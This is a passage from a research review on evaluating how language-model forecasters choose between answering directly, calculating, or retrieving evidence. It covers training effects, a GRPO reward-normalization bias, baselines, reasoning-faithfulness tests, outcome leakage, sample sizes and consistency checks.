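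On the 230 events from the earlier comparison of 12 models, training improved the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Many events had more than two possible outcomes, and giving every outcome an equal chance scored 0.771. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668.

To find out what the agent had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles and no tools. The trained model scored about 0.06 better. They then gave several models the articles each version of the agent had found. The trained agent's articles improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, so the agent had mainly learned to turn evidence into better probabilities.

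Part of that improvement came from caution. Without any articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome an equal chance. The trained model scored 0.765, hardly better than equal chances, but it avoided the penalty for unfounded confidence.

Training can also change a model's route as a side effect. OpenForecaster, a rival method, trained the same starting model to forecast from preselected articles. When later given search tools, the trained model used them 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 times for the starting model. Its Brier score was 0.765, worse than the starting model's.

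The reward for honest probabilities can fail if the training algorithm distorts it. A common algorithm called GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts at the same question, then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Subtracting the average is harmless, but Ye and colleagues proved that the division can shift the probability that training favours. Consider a yes-or-no event with a true chance $q$, and suppose the model's forecasts cluster closely around $p$. Their rewards vary in proportion to $1-p$ if the event happens and to $p$ if it doesn't. After the division, training treats the odds of the event as

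$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the true chance is 20% and the forecasts are also near 20%, the target odds become 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. As the forecasts move towards 6%, the target falls further, so a model that was already calibrated would become overconfident. In experiments, the division made AlphaBet's forecasts too extreme and worsened their score, but hardly changed the accuracy of its top choice.

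Imitation can also teach a model to use tools more. Ye and colleagues used Forecast-Dojo, the environment behind that comparison, to record a large Qwen model as it researched and forecast past events. They then trained a smaller Qwen model to copy these records. On later events, the smaller model used tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more research and how much from better judgement.

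Both agents could use code to estimate a base rate or run a simulation. In principle, rewarding AlphaBet for its final forecast could have taught it when to do each. But none of the main experiments with either agent compares forecasts with and without a base-rate step, or measures whether the agent used base rates on the questions where they help most.

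## How a claim that a model chooses well could be tested

Judging a model's choice of route requires knowing how the other routes would have done on the same question. A test should therefore first make the model answer every question by every route, with a separate prompt for each route, and then let it choose for itself.

### Every route on every question

The forced answers show whether there is anything to choose between. Suppose half of the questions are of type A, such as problems that supply every number, and half are of type B, such as events with little data behind them. A model answers each one directly and by calculation, with these Brier scores (lower is better):

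| | Type A | Type B | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Calculated | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Calculating is better by 0.10 on type A and worse by 0.10 on type B, but the overall averages are equal, so a study that reported only the averages would make it look as if the route doesn't matter. If calculating were better on both types, the model should always calculate, and choosing between routes would not improve on that.

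An experimenter who sorts the questions into types after seeing the scores is likely to find some types on which each route scores better by chance. Defining the types in advance reduces this risk, as does finding them on half of the questions and confirming them on the other half.

The difference between routes also has to persist when the model answers again. Potash checked this by asking some questions in three wordings. Direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 0.26 in log-odds for both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For GLM, most of the difference changed with the wording. The persistent part was only 0.11 and could be zero, compared with 0.28 for Gemini. A chooser can learn only from the persistent part, and averaging a few repeated answers reduces the rest.

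### Baselines for a chooser

Once the forced answers exist, an experimenter can record which route the model picks for each question and look up the answer that route gave. This keeps the quality of the choice separate from any effect of the choosing prompt on the answer. In the example, different ways of choosing would score as follows:

| Way of choosing | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always direct, or always calculated | 0.175 |
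| At random, with the model's own mix of routes | 0.175 |
| A model that picks the better route 80% of the time | 0.145 |
| The better route for each type | 0.125 |

The model in the third row scores 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12 on type A and 0.17 on type B. It clearly has some ability to choose, but always calculating on type A and always answering directly on type B does better. Anyone who can tell the types apart therefore doesn't need the model's choices. To beat this rule, the model would have to recognize the exceptions to it within each type.

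The random control is most useful when one route scores better overall but takes more computation. Suppose 80% of the questions are of type A, and that always answering directly then scores 0.19 and always calculating scores 0.13, where lower is better. A model that calculates on a random 90% of questions scores 0.136, which is better than 0.19 even though it chose at random. Another model calculates on only half of the questions, all of them type A, and scores 0.14. That is worse than always calculating, but calculating on a random half would score 0.16, so this model has saved computation by choosing well.

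A further rival is the average of the routes, which requires no choice at all. For two forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$ of each event,

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{average}} = \frac{\text{Brier}_1 + \text{Brier}_2}{2} - \frac{\text{mean of }(p_1-p_2)^2}{4}$$

If there are equal numbers of each type and the two routes typically differ by 35 percentage points, the average of their probabilities scores 0.175 − 0.031 = 0.144, which matches the model that chooses correctly 80% of the time. But averaging requires running both routes, so a fair comparison gives the choosing model the same amount of compute, for example by letting it run its chosen route several times.

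### Choosing with hindsight

Some studies also report the score from picking the better route for each question after the outcome is known. As in the tests of when to reason, part of the gain comes from luck, and that part can be large. Suppose an event has a true chance of 40%, and the two routes give 30% and 50%. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.25. With hindsight, one would pick 50% if the event happened and 30% if it didn't, for an average of

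$$0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.154$$

A forecaster who knew the true probability and stated it would average 0.24. Choosing the route in hindsight therefore scores better than even perfect knowledge of the probability. This problem doesn't arise in tasks with a known true probability, such as Bayes problems, because an experimenter can check which route came closer to it without using the outcome.

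### A matched-mix control in use

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) used a matched-mix control to test a related choice, between answering from memory and looking at documents first. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 3,000 questions from six sets. For each question, the model first gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, a program retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. Sah and colleagues set the thresholds on separate questions and scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is perfect.

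| When the model retrieved passages | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.401 |
| Always | 0.467 |
| On random questions, as often as the confidence rule | 0.459 |
| When its stated confidence was low | 0.483 |
| Whenever hindsight showed that it helped | 0.523 |

The confidence rule beat the random control in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 0.43 and 0.53, but it still helped identify questions where retrieval was useful.

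Some of the advantage does not come from choosing when to retrieve, though. On one question set, GPT-5.5's confidence was below the threshold for all 500 questions, so the rule and the random control both retrieved every time. The rule still scored 0.666 against the control's 0.651, and this combination is one of the 17 wins. The difference must come from the extra confidence step, the prompts or chance. Sah and colleagues point out that their control recombined answers from the "never" and "always" runs and did not repeat the confidence step. They suggest using a random router that goes through the same steps as the rule.

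The rule retrieved 20% fewer passages than always retrieving, but asking for the provisional answer and confidence raised total token use by 28%. Nobody compared the rule with another way of using those tokens, such as answering twice with passages and combining the answers.

### Whether the named route produced the number

A model can write out a calculation and then give a number that it would have given anyway. An experimenter can test for this by altering a figure in the calculation and checking whether the answer changes by the right amount. In the Clermont-Ferrand example, the model used an average of 4°C and a standard deviation of 4°C, and gave a 16% chance of exceeding 8°C. The experimenter could copy the reply up to the standard deviation, change that figure to 8°C and let the model continue. The chance on a bell curve would then be 31%. If the model still answers 16%, the calculation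 did not produce the number.

When a model starts from a recalled base rate, its answer is harder to predict exactly, because the model adjusts the rate for the case. In the example, the model started from "about half of all years" and arrived at 30%. Changing "half" to "a quarter" should lower the answer, to 12.5% if the model makes the same adjustment in odds. This kind of test is unnecessary for sampling when a program does the counting.

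The experiment also needs harmless edits, such as a rewording that leaves every figure the same, to show how much the answer changes when nothing relevant has changed. The altered figure has to be plausible, because it is sensible for a model to ignore an absurd standard deviation.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran tests of this kind on 12 open models, using tasks in which the intermediate steps determine the answer. In a fact-checking task, for example, the answers to a few yes-or-no questions determined the verdict. On average, the models' verdicts agreed with their own answers 72% of the time, but agreed both before and after the answers were edited only 49% of the time. When the largest Qwen model predicted the output of short programs, its predictions agreed with its own written trace of the program 74% of the time but followed an edited trace only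 17% of the time. It could probably work out the output from the code without the trace.

A match between a written calculation and the final number is weak evidence that the calculation affected that number. When Somov and colleagues had an external tool compute the answer from the steps, most of the problem disappeared. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so recent reasoning models might follow their steps more closely.

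Editing the text can also exaggerate a step's influence. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of invented facts and write down each intermediate result. When they replaced a result in the text, the final answer changed to the one the replacement implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the activations for that result, the answer changed this way in 76.9%. A model may follow an altered transcript even if its own answer came partly from something other than the written steps, so text edits give something like an upper limit on how much a written step matters.

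The result also depends on which replies the experimenter counts. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right and follows the edit on 54 of those, but on only 20 of the 40 it gets wrong. It follows the edit on 90% of the problems it gets right and 74% overall. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this effect on arithmetic problems and found that counting only the right answers raised the rate for GLM-5.3 by 7.4 percentage points. A test of routes should include all replies, since a model may calculate on easy questions and guess on hard ones.

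Forecasts are harder to test because no formula gives the correct response to an edit. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. This moved the stated probability by more than five points in 460 cases, and in 107 of them (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. The reasoning left out the influence of false evidence much less often. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article, the model adopted its claim without mentioning the source on only 2.5% of questions.

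They also forced a 32-billion-parameter version to answer without any reasoning. Its stated confidence was almost the same as with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and no systematic shift. An experimenter should run this check first, because if a model gives the same number with and without the calculation, choosing to calculate doesn't improve the answer.

### How many questions a test needs

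If $\delta$ is the true difference in Brier score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference on individual questions, then an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 3,100. The gain of 0.03 in the example would take about 350.

The formula assumes that both methods answer the same questions, which removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that comparing separate confidence intervals can miss a forecaster that is slightly better on every question. Pairing the answers by question helps even more when one method is a chooser. With looked-up answers, the difference between the chooser and a fixed route is zero wherever the model picked that route. If that happens on half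 of the questions and $\sigma$ is 0.2 on the rest, detecting an overall difference of 0.01 takes about 1,600 questions.

Most published comparisons are much smaller. With 100 questions and one model, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.056, which is larger than any effect that Schoenegger and colleagues found. They pooled four models, which gave them somewhat more precision. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports the same difficulty with 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. The standard deviation of the paired differences in log loss was 0.117 in one condition and 0.237 in another. The observed effects were 0.020 and 0.022, but the smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.023 and 0.047. *Foresight Arena* (2026) calculates that detecting edges of 0.003 to 0.008 over a betting market would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

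Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Ten questions about one election may all depend on the same result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for this clustering. If questions come in groups of five, for example, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs three times as many questions, or about 9,400 instead of 3,100.

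### Leaked outcomes and new subjects

A model that has already seen an event's outcome can appear to forecast it well, which could distort a comparison of routes to a probability. A prompt to recall similar cases might lead the model to recall the event itself, while a prompt to calculate might not. Recalling would then look like the better route, but this advantage would disappear on future events.

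Even a partial memory of the outcome has a large effect on a model's score. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without any memory of the outcome, a partial memory moves it halfway to certainty, to 70%, and the event happens. The squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that, in general, half of the leaked signal gives three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer.

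Researchers often look for leaked outcomes by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs. Four models still did better on the older questions, relative to human forecasters, although none could have seen the outcomes. This is probably because models know more about the period just before their cutoff, which helps them predict events soon afterwards. Researchers therefore can't tell a leak from legitimate recent knowledge by scores alone. Comparing the model with one that has an earlier cutoff can help, if the knowledge of both becomes outdated in the same way.

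Fezzi used the difference between the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 to test whether memory explained Claude's lead on cancer trials. If it did, the lead should have been largest on trials that ended between the two cutoffs. The lead in AUROC was only 0.01 in the part of that window closest to Claude's cutoff, and 0.24 on trials that ended after both cutoffs, although the second figure comes from just 43 trials.

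The questions themselves can reveal outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is 2025 and that the question has been settled can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Date limits on searches also fail to keep out later information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only later. The safest test is to use events that haven't happened yet and wait for their outcomes.

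A test should also cover subjects that were absent from the model's training. A model may have learned to calculate whenever a question contains percentages. That habit would work well on similar questions but badly on one where the percentages are irrelevant and a base rate would give a better estimate. The most informative questions are those in which such surface cues don't indicate the best method.

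The experimenter also has to fix the protocol before comparing routes, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that a change of context can reverse which measure looks better. The rule for choosing may need to be set separately for each model. In the retrieval study, the same threshold sent 98.5% of questions to retrieval for GPT-5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini.

### Coherence where no outcome exists

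Some forecasts will not resolve for decades, but an experimenter can still check whether they are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. Someone could sell it two bets at those prices, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 either way. Such a guaranteed profit, known as a Dutch book, is possible only if the probabilities are inconsistent.

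Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten consistency checks and compared the results with Brier scores on events that had resolved. More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate, but how strongly the two were linked depended on the check. One check was whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equalled the probability of both. Violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

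Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, because coherence only restricts how they fit together. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%, whose forecasts are coherent but almost certainly wrong.

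Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, but this didn't reliably improve accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy from a method that also takes into account the reasoning behind each forecast. Unlike the numbers alone, the reasoning may show which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence.

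Incoherence, by contrast, proves that at least one estimate is wrong. If a model's direct answer is 30% and its calculation implies 50%, at least one of them is off by at least ten points. In all seven of Potash's models, larger gaps between the two went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. A large gap is therefore a useful warning, though it doesn't show which estimate to trust.

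The method a model uses to reach its probabilities can affect how coherent they are. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges. In one version, they told the model to count how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range, start from those frequencies and then use its judgement. This instruction, which is close to a reference-class prompt, made the probabilities much less coherent, perhaps because the model counted or adjusted differently in each call. Giving the model the counts without the instruction made the probabilities more coherent.

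A model that switches routes can also contradict itself, even when each choice of route is reasonable on its own. In the Clermont-Ferrand example, it might state a 35% chance that 15 December will be warmer, then calculate an 84% chance that it won't be. These probabilities add up to 119%. A test of route choice should include pairs of opposite questions like these, because a Brier score for separate questions would not reveal the contradiction.
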